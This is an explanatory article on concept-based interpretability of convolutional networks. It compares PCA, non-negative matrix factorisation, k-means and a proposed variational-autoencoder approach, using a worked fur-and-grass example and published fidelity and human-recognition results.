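# Variational autoencoders versus PCA and non-negative matrix factorisation for finding concepts in convolutional network activations

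## What does it mean to find concepts in a network's activations?

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a machine-learning model that classifies images by passing them through many layers of small filters. The network learns these filters from labelled images, so nobody knows in advance what a given filter will respond to. Concept-based explanation is the branch of interpretability research that tries to describe the inside of such a network in terms a person would use, such as fur, wheels or lettering. A layer produces thousands of numbers for every image. Researchers usually compress these numbers to a few dozen units at most, then check whether each unit is something a person can recognise and the network uses. They often compress them using one of two long-established statistical techniques, principal component analysis (PCA) and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). In 2025 a group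 at Griffith University in Australia proposed instead using a variational autoencoder (VAE), a neural network that learns to compress its input and rebuild it.

Definitions of "concept" vary. In the review *Concept Embedding Analysis*, Schwalbe (2022) reserves the word for notions that natural language can describe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also includes concepts that a network represents but people have no words for. Under this broader definition, a method could recover exactly what a network computes without giving its users anything they can name.

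### What a layer puts out

A filter in a convolutional layer slides across its input and produces a grid of numbers, one for each position, called a channel. The layer's channels stack into a block of height × width × channels. In ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier used in most experiments on this subject, the last block of layers outputs 7 × 7 × 2048 numbers. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) treats these as 49 positions with 2,048 channel values each. The 2,048 values at one position are the activation there. They roughly describe the patch of the image under that position and much of its surroundings, because deep layers draw on a wide area. None of the values is negative, because the block's last operation, a rectifier (ReLU), replaces negative numbers with zero.

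Most of the methods discussed here analyse a layer by flattening the block into a table with one row for each position in each image. Five hundred images then give 24,500 rows of 2,048 numbers. The table doesn't record which rows came from neighbouring positions, so a method that compresses it row by row can pick up "eye" and "muzzle" but not that one sits above the other.

The simpler method of reading the table one column, or channel, at a time often fails because a channel can respond to unrelated things. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) describe channel 1660 in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50, which responds strongly to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. They traced which channels in the preceding layer drive it in each case, and the two profiles had a cosine similarity of 0.47, where 1 would mean the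 same profile. So the channel does not seem to be detecting a subtle property that clocks and cauliflowers share. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) shows a similar neuron in InceptionV1, an older classifier, that responds to dog noses and metal poles. Conversely, *VisionLogic* (2025) examines a ResNet in which two different features both pick out a fox's ears.

Hesse and colleagues give two possible reasons. The network may encode concepts along directions that do not line up with its channels, so a suitable change of axes would separate them. Or it may encode more concepts than it has channels, so that several must share a channel, which is called superposition. Under superposition, no list of 2,048 or fewer units can be complete. Researchers partly avoid this limit by analysing one class of image at a time. Ten units for each of 1,000 classes gives 10,000 units,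 far more than the number of channels in the layer.

### From hand-picked concepts to discovered ones

If a concept is spread over many channels, the natural thing to look for is a direction in the space of activations. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, gave such a direction the name concept activation vector (CAV). Their recipe needs examples. To find a CAV for "striped", an analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of layer outputs apart. The CAV is the vector at right angles to the boundary between them, pointing to the striped side. (Kim and colleagues flattened the whole layer into one long vector per image. The later methods work with one vector per position, which lets them say where in the picture a concept lies.)

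Kim and colleagues devised Testing with CAVs (TCAV) to test whether the network uses stripes to recognise zebras, which a direction alone does not show. For each zebra picture, they compute the directional derivative of the zebra score along the CAV, which is the rate at which the score rises when the layer's output moves slightly towards "striped". The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which this derivative is positive. Any set of pictures yields a CAV, even if the pictures have nothing in common, so they retrain the CAV many times, typically 500, against fresh random pictures and keep the concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5.

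TCAV tests only the concepts that an analyst supplies. An analyst who supplies "striped" assumes that the network might encode it, and Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024) set out to remove that assumption in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) had already made substantial progress towards this with a method called ACE, described in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*. They took 50 images of one class, cut each into segments at three levels of detail (15, 50 and 80 pieces), resized every segment to full-image size and ran it through Inception-V3, another standard classifier. They then used the k-means algorithm to cluster segments whose layer outputs were close together, discarded the outliers, treated each remaining cluster as a concept and ranked the clusters by TCAV score.

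The results made a good case for discovery, because it found a concept that an analyst could easily have left off a list drawn up by hand. For the class "basketball", the most important cluster was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues inspected 50 of the training images and found a jersey in 48.

However, ACE assigns each segment to one cluster or none, and nobody can recompute the network's prediction from a list of clusters to check how much the explanation leaves out. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, replaced the clustering with matrix factorisation, which can be reversed to approximate the original activations. Later work follows the pattern of their framework, ICE.

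The method first cuts the trained network in two at a chosen layer. The first part, the feature extractor *h*, turns an image *x* into activations; the second, the classifier *g*, turns activations into class scores, so the whole network is *g*(*h*(*x*)). The analyst runs images of a single class through the extractor and flattens the activations into the table of rows described above. A reducer then compresses each row from 2,048 numbers to *c*′ numbers, one score per unit. The analyst chooses *c*′; Zhang and colleagues tried values from 5 to 50. If the reducer is PCA or NMF, each unit is a fixed direction, and the sum of the directions, weighted by their scores (plus a constant offset for PCA), approximates the original activation. Fel, Boutin and colleagues later showed in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) that ACE's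 clustering fits the same description, as the extreme case in which one score is 1 and the others are 0.

The units still have to be shown in a form people can interpret. Each unit has a score at every position, which gives a 7 × 7 map for each image. ICE averages each map to find the images with the highest scores, then shows those images with the high-scoring region highlighted. A person looks at about five of them and decides that the unit represents, say, a dog's muzzle.

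Scoring a unit's importance is easy at the last block of ResNet-50, which is partly why Zhang and colleagues chose that layer. After this block, the network only averages over the 49 positions and takes a weighted sum, with one list of weights *w* for each class. If *p* is a unit's direction, raising the unit's average score by one adds *p*·*w* to the class score in every image. The contributions of all the units, plus a constant, add up exactly to the class score that the network would give the rebuilt activation. This depends on rebuilding the activation as a weighted sum of the units' directions. Kůr and colleagues show that with a non-linear decoder, three common ways of scoring importance can disagree and need not add up.

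That drawback matters for the latest method, *TraNCE* (Akpudo, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which keeps the outline of ICE but replaces its reducer with a VAE. Akpudo, Gao and colleagues argue that weighted sums are too simple for the relationships among channels, especially where classes differ only in fine detail, and they expect a non-linear reducer to find better concepts.

### What "better" can mean

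At least six different properties go under that word, and a method can gain on one while losing on another.

Reconstruction error is the distance between an activation and its reconstruction, averaged over many activations. PCA, NMF and most other reducers work by minimising this error, so it is the criterion they optimise most directly.

To measure fidelity, the experimenter feeds the rebuilt activations to the classifier *g* and compares its output with the original prediction. Zhang and colleagues measured fidelity as both the share of images that keep the same predicted class and the average change in the class score relative to its size. The second measure is stricter because the score can change a lot without changing the predicted class.

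A small reconstruction error guarantees good fidelity up to a point, because the error in the output cannot exceed *L* times the reconstruction error, where *L* is the most by which the classifier can magnify a change in its input. But Kůr and colleagues measured both errors on a ResNet-50 with five kinds of reducer, and at the last block the output error was only about a tenth of that limit. Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that barely affect the classifier's output, and some of the rest cancelled out in the average over positions. A reducer can therefore improve its reconstruction a good deal by capturing detail that makes no difference to the prediction.

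Faithfulness, which is harder to establish, means that the units and the importances assigned to them reflect what the network computes. Some authors measure it by fidelity, which gives a single figure for the whole set of units. Other tests take the units one at a time. Fel and colleagues set units to zero in order of their stated importance and measure how fast the class score falls, which should be quickly if the ranking is right. Schrodi and colleagues removed the saw blade from a picture of a chainsaw and found that the activation's similarity to the matching unit dropped sharply. This result links the unit to the blade but doesn't show whether the network relies on the blade to recognise a chainsaw.

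A unit is meaningful if people can recognise, name and predict what it responds to, so measuring meaningfulness requires human participants. Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 participants to describe clusters in a single word, and on average 56% chose the most common word or a synonym of it. Zhang and colleagues showed participants a highlighted region and asked which of five units it belonged to, so guessing would be right one time in five. Scores computed from the network alone cannot replace such tests, because units can score well without representing anything. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports experiments on classifiers that pass a trained network's activations through a layer of concept scores before predicting. Replacing the learned concepts with random directions left accuracy about the same for a similar number of directions, and with enough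 of them the activations could still be recovered.

Stability across runs means that refitting produces the same units. Fel and colleagues test it by extracting units from different subsets of the images, pairing each unit with its closest counterpart, and measuring the angle between them. Akpudo and colleagues point out that NMF can produce different factors each time, even on the same data, because it starts from random values. A unit that does not reappear after refitting is poor evidence about the network, even if it looked clear in the first fit.

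Latent smoothness, which applies chiefly to the VAE, means that nearby codes decode to similar activations and that codes between two real ones decode to plausible activations. Akpudo and colleagues count it among the VAE's advantages. Smoothness is a property of the space of codes as a whole, and does not by itself show that any one unit has a meaning.

A unit can score well on reconstruction and meaningfulness yet explain almost nothing about why the network made its prediction. Asphalt, for example, appears in almost every photograph of a police van, so a reducer that minimises reconstruction error is likely to assign a unit to it, and anyone shown the highlighted regions could name it. But when Ghorbani and colleagues ranked the concepts for this class, the lettering "Police" was important to the prediction and the asphalt was not.

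## How do PCA and non-negative matrix factorisation take activations apart?

PCA, NMF and the k-means clustering inside ACE look like three unrelated procedures, but they solve one problem under different restrictions. Call the table of activations *A*, with one row for each activation and one column for each channel. Each method looks for two smaller tables, *U* and *V*, such that

*A* ≈ *UV*ᵀ

Each of the *k* columns of *V* is a unit, a direction with one value per channel. Each row of *U* lists the weights, or scores, of the units in one activation. (The ᵀ swaps the rows and columns of *V* so that the sizes match.) For a single activation *a*, the equation is *a* ≈ *u*₁*v*₁ + … + *u*ₖ*v*ₖ, the weighted sum of fixed directions described earlier. All three methods try to minimise ‖*A* − *UV*ᵀ‖², the squared difference between the table and its reconstruction, summed over all cells.

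Fel and colleagues use this shared form to treat concept extraction as dictionary learning, a long-studied problem in which an algorithm learns a small set of elements (the dictionary, here *V*) and represents each data point as a combination of them. In their account, the methods differ in what they forbid:

| Method | Restriction | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | Each row of *U* contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros | Every activation becomes a copy of one cluster centre |
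| PCA | The columns of *V* have length 1 and lie at right angles to each other | Weights can be positive or negative, and are rarely zero |
| NMF | Neither *U* nor *V* contains a negative number | Units can only add to each other, and many weights are zero |

Sparse autoencoders fit the same scheme, with a neural network computing the weights.

A small example shows how much the restriction matters. Imagine a layer with three channels, in which fur produces the pattern *p*₁ = (2, 0, 1) and grass produces *p*₂ = (0, 2, 1). Four positions in some images give these activations:

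- (2, 0, 1), which is fur alone
- (0, 2, 1), which is grass alone
- (2, 2, 2), which is fur and grass together
- (4, 0, 2), which is fur at double strength

An analyst has only the four rows of numbers and wants to get fur and grass back.

With two clusters, the best k-means solution groups the two fur activations around the centre (3, 0, 1.5) and the other two around (1, 2, 1.5). The fur centre has the right proportions. The other centre combines grass with half a unit of fur, because k-means must assign the mixed activation to a single cluster. The total squared error is 5.

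### PCA and the smallest possible error

PCA starts by subtracting the average activation, here (2, 1, 1.5), from every row. It then finds the direction along which the resulting rows vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of channels varies together.

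In the example, the first direction is about (0.85, −0.50, 0.17), or 0.42*p*₁ − 0.25*p*₂, which is roughly "fur minus grass". It accounts for 83% of the variance. The second is about (0.34, 0.76, 0.55), or 0.17*p*₁ + 0.38*p*₂, a blend of the two patterns. Neither direction matches the fur or grass pattern. PCA could not have returned both patterns, because its directions must be at right angles and the two patterns overlap in the third channel.

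The case for PCA rests on a theorem usually named after Eckart and Young. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any table as a sum of terms, each with one direction, one list of weights and a size *σ*. By this theorem, keeping the *k* largest terms gives the smallest squared error of any table of rank *k* or less, meaning any table that *k* directions can build. That error is the sum of the squares of the discarded sizes. Gillis (2014) explains in *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* that the SVD is equivalent to PCA once the average has been subtracted. Hsu's lecture notes, *Non-negative matrix factorization*, add that the same truncation minimises the spectral error, which is the worst error along any single direction.

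In the example, the squared sizes are 10.77 and 2.23. Keeping one PCA direction therefore leaves a squared error of 2.23, less than half the error of k-means with two clusters. Keeping both directions leaves no error. On the activations used for fitting, neither NMF nor k-means can have a lower squared error than PCA with the same number of units. A non-linear decoder can, because the theorem covers only weighted sums.

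PCA can also be computed reliably. Although the error is not a convex function of *U* and *V* together, Gillis (2017) notes in *Introduction to Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* that without further restrictions every local minimum is also a global one, so an algorithm cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. PCA's directions are also nested, so an analyst who asks for eleven instead of ten gets the same ten and one more.

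None of this makes the directions meaningful. PCA's two directions rebuild the four activations perfectly, but so do the fur and grass directions, or any other two that span the same plane. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018) give the general argument in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*. For any invertible *k* × *k* matrix *Q*, replacing *U* with *UQ* and *V*ᵀ with *Q*⁻¹*V*ᵀ leaves the product unchanged, and therefore the error too. PCA picks one of these equally good solutions (barring ties in the variance) by requiring right angles and ranking directions by variance, but nothing about a network suggests that its concepts should be at right angles or line up with the greatest variance.

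Lee and Seung, in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, describe PCA as relying on cancellations, where one direction adds too much to some channels and another subtracts the excess. This causes at least three problems for anyone interpreting the units.

A single PCA direction can represent one concept with positive scores and another with negative scores. On the first direction, double-strength fur scores 2.28 and grass scores −2.28. The usual display shows only the highest-scoring images, so a viewer would see fur and miss the grass. The sign of a PCA direction is arbitrary, so another implementation might show only the grass.

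Dropping some directions can leave negative values in the reconstruction, because the terms that would have cancelled them are missing. Rebuilding (4, 0, 2) from the average and the first direction alone gives about (3.94, −0.14, 1.90), and a ReLU layer cannot output −0.14. Fel and colleagues list this among PCA's weaknesses, because the classifier then receives a kind of input that never occurs in normal use. Setting the negative values to zero would avoid the problem, but the reconstruction would no longer be a weighted sum.

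PCA can also miss a concept that is present in every activation. If every activation contained the same amount of fur, the fur would be subtracted with the average and no direction would represent it. Fel and colleagues give the example of a dog's head, which might not appear important to the class "dog" under PCA if it is in every example. This matters when researchers analyse one class at a time, because the images in a class often share the features that define it.

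### Parts that can only be added

NMF prevents units from cancelling each other out. Paatero and Tapper introduced the method in 1994, and it became popular after Lee and Seung published an article on it in *Nature* in 1999. Gillis reproduces their best-known demonstration, which compresses 2,429 small photographs of faces to 49 units. The units look like eyes, noses, moustaches and lips, whereas PCA's units for such data spread over the whole face.

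The restriction helps to produce parts because no unit can remove what another has added. If a unit contained both a nose and a moustache, using it to rebuild a clean-shaven face would add an unwanted moustache. Units that cover less can help rebuild more faces. The restriction also tends to produce zeros. At a solution, each entry of *U* and *V* is either zero or at a value where a small change no longer affects the error, and many entries end up at zero because they cannot go negative.

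With two units, NMF recovers *p*₁ and *p*₂ from the four activations, along with the weights used to build the example: (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 0). The reconstruction error is zero, the same as for PCA with two directions, so it gives no reason to prefer either answer.

Activations after a ReLU suit NMF because they contain no negative values. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) applies NMF to image crops instead of positions. It passes each crop through the network, averages each channel over all positions, and uses the result as one row of *A*. *Beyond Heatmaps* (2026) finds its concepts the same way, then uses another network to model how they relate. For layers that can output negative values, *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2024) applies a ReLU before factorising the activations, which makes NMF possible but discards any information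 the negative values carried.

NMF's units are not nested, so adding one may change the existing concepts instead of just extending the list. With one unit, the best NMF solution for the example points along about (0.81, 0.24, 0.53), which is mostly fur with some grass. With two units, separate fur and grass directions replace it. Gillis calls choosing the number of units "rather tricky" and lists the usual approaches: trial and error, looking at how quickly the SVD's sizes shrink, and asking someone who knows the data.

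### How an algorithm finds the parts

NMF minimises ‖*A* − *UV*ᵀ‖² subject to *U* ≥ 0 and *V* ≥ 0. These constraints, which PCA does not have, make the problem much harder. Even deciding whether a table has an exact factorisation with a given number of non-negative units is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The problem becomes convex, and much easier, when either *U* or *V* is fixed, so practical algorithms alternate between improving *U* and improving *V*.

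Lee and Seung proposed a rule that needs no step size. In the notation used here, it is

*U* ← *U* ∘ (*AV*) / (*UV*ᵀ*V*)

*V* ← *V* ∘ (*A*ᵀ*U*) / (*VU*ᵀ*U*)

where ∘ and / multiply and divide entry by entry. Each number gets multiplied by a ratio, which is above 1 if raising the number would reduce the error and below 1 if lowering it would. Since the ratios are never negative, the numbers stay non-negative without any further checks.

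Suppose the algorithm already has the right directions and needs the weights for (4, 0, 2), starting from a guess of 1 for each unit. The numerators are the dot products of the activation with fur and grass, 10 and 2, and both denominators are 6. The fur weight rises to 1.67 and the grass weight falls to 0.33, which cuts the squared error from 8 to 0.89. Another step gives weights of 1.92 and 0.20, with an error of 0.20. The weights approach the correct values of 2 and 0, although the grass weight never reaches exactly zero.

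Lee and Seung proved that these updates never increase the error, but repeating them does not always lead to a local optimum, contrary to what they concluded. Gillis points out that an entry that equals zero stays at zero when multiplied, even if raising it would improve the fit. One remedy is to reset such entries to a small positive value. The updates are also slow. When Gillis compared four algorithms on the face images and on a collection of documents, hierarchical alternating least squares, which solves for one column at a time, gave the best results within the time limit.

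The simplest starting values are random numbers, which is why refitting can give different units. Starting values can also come from k-means centres, a selection of data points, or the SVD. The SVD-based method makes the values non-negative by splitting each SVD term into its positive and negative parts and keeping the larger. *FACE* (2025), a concept-extraction method for neural networks, starts this way to make fitting faster and more stable. A fixed starting point makes the result repeatable, but the result can still be poor, because fitting can end in the same bad local minimum every time. Gillis suggests trying several starting points and keeping the best solution.

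Keeping the best solution doesn't help if several different solutions have the same error.

### When is the answer unique?

Gillis and Rajkó (2022), in *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, call an exact factorisation unique if every other exact factorisation with the same number of units differs only in the order and scale of the units. Order and scale can always be changed without affecting the reconstruction. For example, doubling the fur direction and halving its weights gives the same result, so the raw size of an NMF weight can't be interpreted until the directions are scaled to a common length.

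With two units, the factorisation is unique exactly when each unit has a channel in which it is positive and the other is zero, and an activation in which it appears without the other. The example meets this condition because only fur is positive in the first channel, only grass is positive in the second, and the data include an activation of each alone. Geometrically, the four activations lie in a wedge whose edges are fur and grass. The wedge can't be narrower because there are activations on both edges, and it can't be wider because that would make some channel negative.

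Both requirements matter. If the activation for grass alone, (0, 2, 1), is removed, NMF can rebuild the other three perfectly using fur and (2, 2, 2), which is fur and grass combined. It can do so equally well using fur and grass, or fur and any vector between grass and (2, 2, 2). The remaining activations still determine fur but not grass, because none of them show that grass can occur without fur. No algorithm could therefore recover grass by fitting them more closely.

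If we restore that activation but let grass also produce some output in the first channel, so that its pattern is (1, 2, 1), fur no longer has a channel to itself. Subtracting half of fur from grass gives (0, 2, 0.5), which still has no negative numbers, and slightly larger fur weights make up the difference. NMF can therefore return either pattern for grass and still reconstruct the activations exactly.

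With more than two units, no such simple test is known, but some conditions are known to guarantee a unique factorisation. The best known is separability, which requires every unit to have an activation in which it appears alone and a channel that only it uses. The requirement about activations comes from the analysis of satellite images. According to *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025), it is known there as the pure-pixel assumption, meaning that for every material in the scene, some pixel contains only that material.

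A weaker condition, called "sufficiently scattered", also works. It lets every activation be a mixture as long as the mixtures are varied enough. Fu and colleagues describe a cone that touches every wall of the non-negative region. The activations' weights must spread out enough to enclose this cone, but they don't have to reach the region's corners. The same must hold for the channels. Checking the condition is NP-hard in general. According to *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022), both tables are unlikely to meet it in practice. The weights typically do, because they contain many zeros, but the directions often do not. Researchers therefore add further preferences to NMF, such as sparser weights or directions that enclose the data as tightly as possible.

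Zeros matter in all these conditions. Donoho and Stodden show in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* that if every value in the table is strictly positive, the data lie away from the boundary of the non-negative region, and many different sets of non-negative directions can enclose them.

Donoho and Stodden also tested a case in which NMF should nearly succeed. They drew 256 pictures of a stick figure, covering every combination of four positions for each of its four limbs. NMF correctly separated the 16 limb positions, but faint copies of the torso, which appeared in every picture, contaminated several of the limb units. Both methods therefore have trouble isolating a feature that every image of a class shares. PCA absorbs it into the average if its strength is constant, while NMF may spread it across other units.

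NMF's success in the example may not carry over to a real layer, because a network's activations meet these conditions only partly. Gillis considers separability unreasonable for whole faces, since no photograph of a face shows only a nose. Splitting images into positions or crops should help, because a patch could plausibly show only fur. ReLU layers also produce many zeros. But deep layers draw on a wide area around each position, which mixes neighbouring features. Averaging over positions, as CRAFT does, also removes zeros, because a channel's average is zero only if the channel is zero everywhere in the crop. Finally, the theorems assume an exact factorisation, whereas a few dozen units only approximate real activations.

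### What "linear" refers to

PCA, NMF and k-means are all linear decompositions because they use a linear function to turn weights back into an activation. For example, if NMF finds a fur component with direction (2, 0, 1), increasing its weight by one adds (2, 0, 1) to the rebuilt activation, whatever other components are present. Each component can therefore be a single direction in activation space and serve as a concept activation vector (CAV).

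Encoding, the step from an activation to its weights, can be linear or nonlinear. In PCA it is linear apart from subtracting the average, because each weight is the dot product of the centred activation with one direction. K-means encodes nonlinearly by picking the nearest centre, so a small change in the activation can abruptly change which centre is picked.

For NMF, CRAFT keeps the directions fixed and finds the non-negative weights that best rebuild the new activation, a problem called non-negative least squares. If this encoding were linear, the weights for the sum of two activations would equal the sum of their separate weights. With the fur and grass directions, the best weights for (3, 0, 0) are 1.2 for fur and 0 for grass, and the best weights for (0, 3, 0) are 0 and 1.2. But the best weights for their sum, (3, 3, 0), are 1 and 1, not 1.2 and 1.2. They differ because NMF doesn't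 allow negative weights. Without that restriction, (3, 0, 0) would have a grass weight of −0.25 instead of 0, while the weights for (3, 3, 0) would still be 1 and 1.

Mikriukov and colleagues avoid this optimisation by multiplying a new activation directly with each direction, for NMF as well as PCA. This is fast and linear, and it gives the correct weights for PCA, whose directions are perpendicular, when the activations are centred. NMF's directions usually overlap, so the scores differ from the weights that the optimisation would find. For example, the activation of fur alone, (2, 0, 1), gets a score of 5 for fur and 1 for grass, although no grass is present, because the two patterns share a channel. A map of these scores would show faint grass wherever there is fur, even though the factorisation had separated the two patterns perfectly.

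## Does PCA or NMF give the better units?

In theory, PCA should reconstruct activations best and NMF should give units that people recognise more easily. Zhang and colleagues tested both expectations when they introduced ICE, comparing PCA, NMF and k-means on the same networks and images, with the same display. Their results and a set of measurements from 2023 are the baseline that a VAE has to beat.

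### How well the prediction survives

The fidelity test used two ResNet-50 classifiers. One sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a general collection of objects and animals, and the other identifies the 200 bird species in the CUB dataset. For each class, Zhang and colleagues fitted each method to the last block's activations on training images, using 5 to 50 units in steps of 5. They then measured fidelity on images they had not used for fitting. The evaluation took about 1,000 hours of computing.

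If *F*(*i*) is the network's score for image *i* and *F̂*(*i*) is the score it gives the rebuilt activations, the stricter of the two fidelity measures is

relative score error = Σ|*F*(*i*) − *F̂*(*i*)| / Σ|*F*(*i*)|

Zhang and colleagues computed this for the correct class only and averaged it over all classes.

PCA came first on this measure and on the share of images that kept their predicted class. NMF was close behind, although the gap widened as the number of units grew, and k-means was last. PCA can use negative numbers and starts from the average activation, which both give it an advantage over NMF here. The gap may also widen because only PCA's units are nested. K-means does badly because it keeps so little information. With ten clusters, it replaces the 2,048 numbers at a position with one of ten centres, which is just over three bits.

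The difference between PCA and NMF would hardly matter for many purposes. With 30 or more units, a classifier running on the rebuilt activations lost only 2–5% in accuracy under either method. Zhang and colleagues suggest that someone who needs an exact explanation could accept this loss and replace the original classifier with the approximate one, whose output the units fully account for. Critics in 2026 questioned whether high fidelity also shows that the units are faithful.

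### Which units people recognise

Zhang and colleagues recruited people for the second test through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They added a third network, Inception-V3 trained on ImageNet, and randomly assigned each participant to one network and one method. The 157 people who finished formed nine groups of about 17.

In each trial, participants matched a highlighted region to one of five candidate units from the same class, each represented by five example images. They then described each candidate in one or two words. Participants practised on five images and were then tested on 15, each from a different class.

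To build a trial, Zhang and colleagues fitted ten units to the class and kept the five with the highest weights for the class score. They picked one of these at random as the target and chose a test image from the 10% that scored highest on it. Otherwise, a participant might have had to look for something the image didn't show, such as a dog's tail in a picture of its head.

Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Each p-value in the table is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good. Zhang and colleagues adjusted the p-values for the number of comparisons.

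| Network and images | NMF | k-means | PCA | p, NMF vs k-means | p, NMF vs PCA | p, k-means vs PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% | 0.159 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% | 0.019 | < 0.001 | 0.754 |
| ResNet-50, CUB | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% | 1.00 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |

NMF beat PCA in all three settings, by 23 to 37 percentage points. Its lead over k-means is much less certain, because only the Inception-V3 result is statistically significant. Groups of 17 are small enough to miss a moderate difference, so the eight-point gap on ResNet-50 could be real or could be chance. K-means clearly beat PCA on both ResNet-50 networks but not on Inception-V3. (The k-means method here clusters the activations at each position. ACE clusters image segments, so this is a stand-in for ACE and not a test of it.)

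The participants' impressions poorly reflected how well they did. On ResNet-50 with ImageNet, people who saw PCA units reported 78.3% confidence on average, and people who saw NMF units 77.7%, although the NMF group was right about twice as often. Zhang and colleagues also asked whether participants understood the explanations and found them satisfying, sufficient and complete. None of these ratings differed significantly between methods on either ImageNet network. The similarity between different people's descriptions of the same unit, measured by comparing word vectors, did not differ significantly either.

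Some of these measures did differ between the methods on the bird images. Descriptions agreed more for NMF and k-means (0.70 each) than for PCA (0.59), and NMF users were more confident than PCA users (79.5% against 61.1%). K-means also scored higher than PCA for satisfaction (4.1 against 3.0), but NMF's score of 3.7 was not significantly different from either.

Some details of the design may have made PCA look worse than it is. ICE rescales each unit's map to run from 0 to 1, then highlights everything above 0.5. NMF scores can't fall below zero, so the highlighted positions are always ones where the unit is present, but PCA scores can be negative. If they ran from −4 to 2 in an image, the cut-off would be −1, and the highlighted region would include positions with less of the pattern than average. The choice of candidates may also be a problem, because reversing a PCA direction reverses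 the sign of its weight, so picking the five highest weights could depend on an arbitrary sign. However, Zhang and colleagues excluded participants who scored below 20%, which probably raised the average of the weakest groups.

The display seems unlikely to account for the whole gap, because the previous section's example with fur and grass gives good reasons to expect PCA's directions to mix concepts. Zhang and colleagues explain their results similarly, using "mouth" and "eyes" as the two concepts. They also point out that k-means can split one concept into two by putting its weak and strong examples in separate clusters.

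### Five other measurements

In 2023 Fel and colleagues compared the same three methods on ten ImageNet classes, using the second-to-last layer of three networks: EfficientNetV2, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2. They used 16,000 images for each class and took five measurements, none of which involved participants:

- Relative error is the size of the reconstruction error divided by the size of the activations. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and replacing every activation with zeros would score 1.
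- Sparsity, as the table reports it, is the share of weights that are zero. A high value means that each activation uses only a few of the units.
- Stability is the refitting test described earlier, which pairs up units from different subsets of the images, here 1,000 at a time. Lower values are better.
- Distribution distance compares the rebuilt activations with the originals as two clouds of points. It is the smallest average distance that the points in one cloud would have to move to form the other.
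- The out-of-distribution score measures how far a rebuilt activation lies from the nearest original one. A high value means that the classifier is receiving inputs unlike those it normally handles.

The three numbers in each cell are for EfficientNetV2, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, in that order.

| Measurement | PCA | NMF | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative error (lower is better) | 0.60 / 0.54 / 0.73 | 0.63 / 0.57 / 0.75 | 0.72 / 0.66 / 0.84 |
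| Sparsity (higher is better) | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.68 / 0.44 / 0.64 | 0.95 / 0.95 / 0.95 |
| Stability (lower is better) | 0.41 / 0.38 / 0.43 | 0.17 / 0.14 / 0.16 | 0.07 / 0.08 / 0.04 |
| Distribution distance (lower is better) | 0.47 / 0.17 / 0.24 | 0.38 / 0.21 / 0.24 | 0.46 / 0.21 / 0.33 |
| Out-of-distribution score (lower is better) | 2.44 / 0.36 / 0.16 | 1.98 / 0.29 / 0.15 | 1.76 / 0.29 / 0.15 |

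The first two rows follow largely from the definitions of the methods. PCA has the smallest error, as the Eckart–Young theorem predicts, but NMF's error is only 0.02 or 0.03 higher. K-means uses one unit per activation, so a sparsity of 0.95 implies about 20 units.

The stability row is more surprising, because NMF was more stable than PCA despite its random starting values. This test changes the images, and PCA's directions depend heavily on which images it gets. A likely reason is that when two directions account for nearly the same variance, a small change in the data can rotate one into the other. The sign of a PCA direction is also arbitrary, so PCA would have scored lower if the pairing treated a direction and its reverse as different. NMF's random start is still a drawback, but it reduced stability much less here than PCA's sensitivity to the sample did.

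PCA also has the worst out-of-distribution score on all three networks, which fits the earlier objection about negative values. The gap is noticeable on EfficientNetV2 but almost disappears on MobileNetV2, where the scores are 0.16 and 0.15. On ResNet-50, however, PCA preserves the overall distribution of activations best.

Fel and colleagues conclude that NMF offers the best balance, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats this conclusion. NMF alone scores best in only one of the table's 15 comparisons, the distribution distance on EfficientNetV2. The argument for NMF is that it is never the only method in last place and stays close to PCA on reconstruction. Someone who cared only about sparsity and stability would choose k-means, but it assigns each patch a single unit, even if the patch contains both fur and grass.

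The choice of layer also matters. When Fel and colleagues repeated the measurements after each block of ResNet-50, the results were generally best after the last one, which is where ICE extracts its units.

### Reconstruction did not predict recognition

On ResNet-50, PCA's relative error was slightly lower than NMF's, but people identified PCA's units only about half as often in the matching task on ImageNet. The two studies used different images and numbers of units, so their results indicate a trade-off between accuracy and recognition but not its exact size.

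How clear the units are seems to depend on which solutions a method rules out. NMF rules out cancellation between units, which removes many of the mixed directions that PCA can return and makes reconstruction only slightly worse. Losing more information doesn't in itself make units clearer, since k-means lost far more than NMF and its units were no easier to recognise in any of the three settings.

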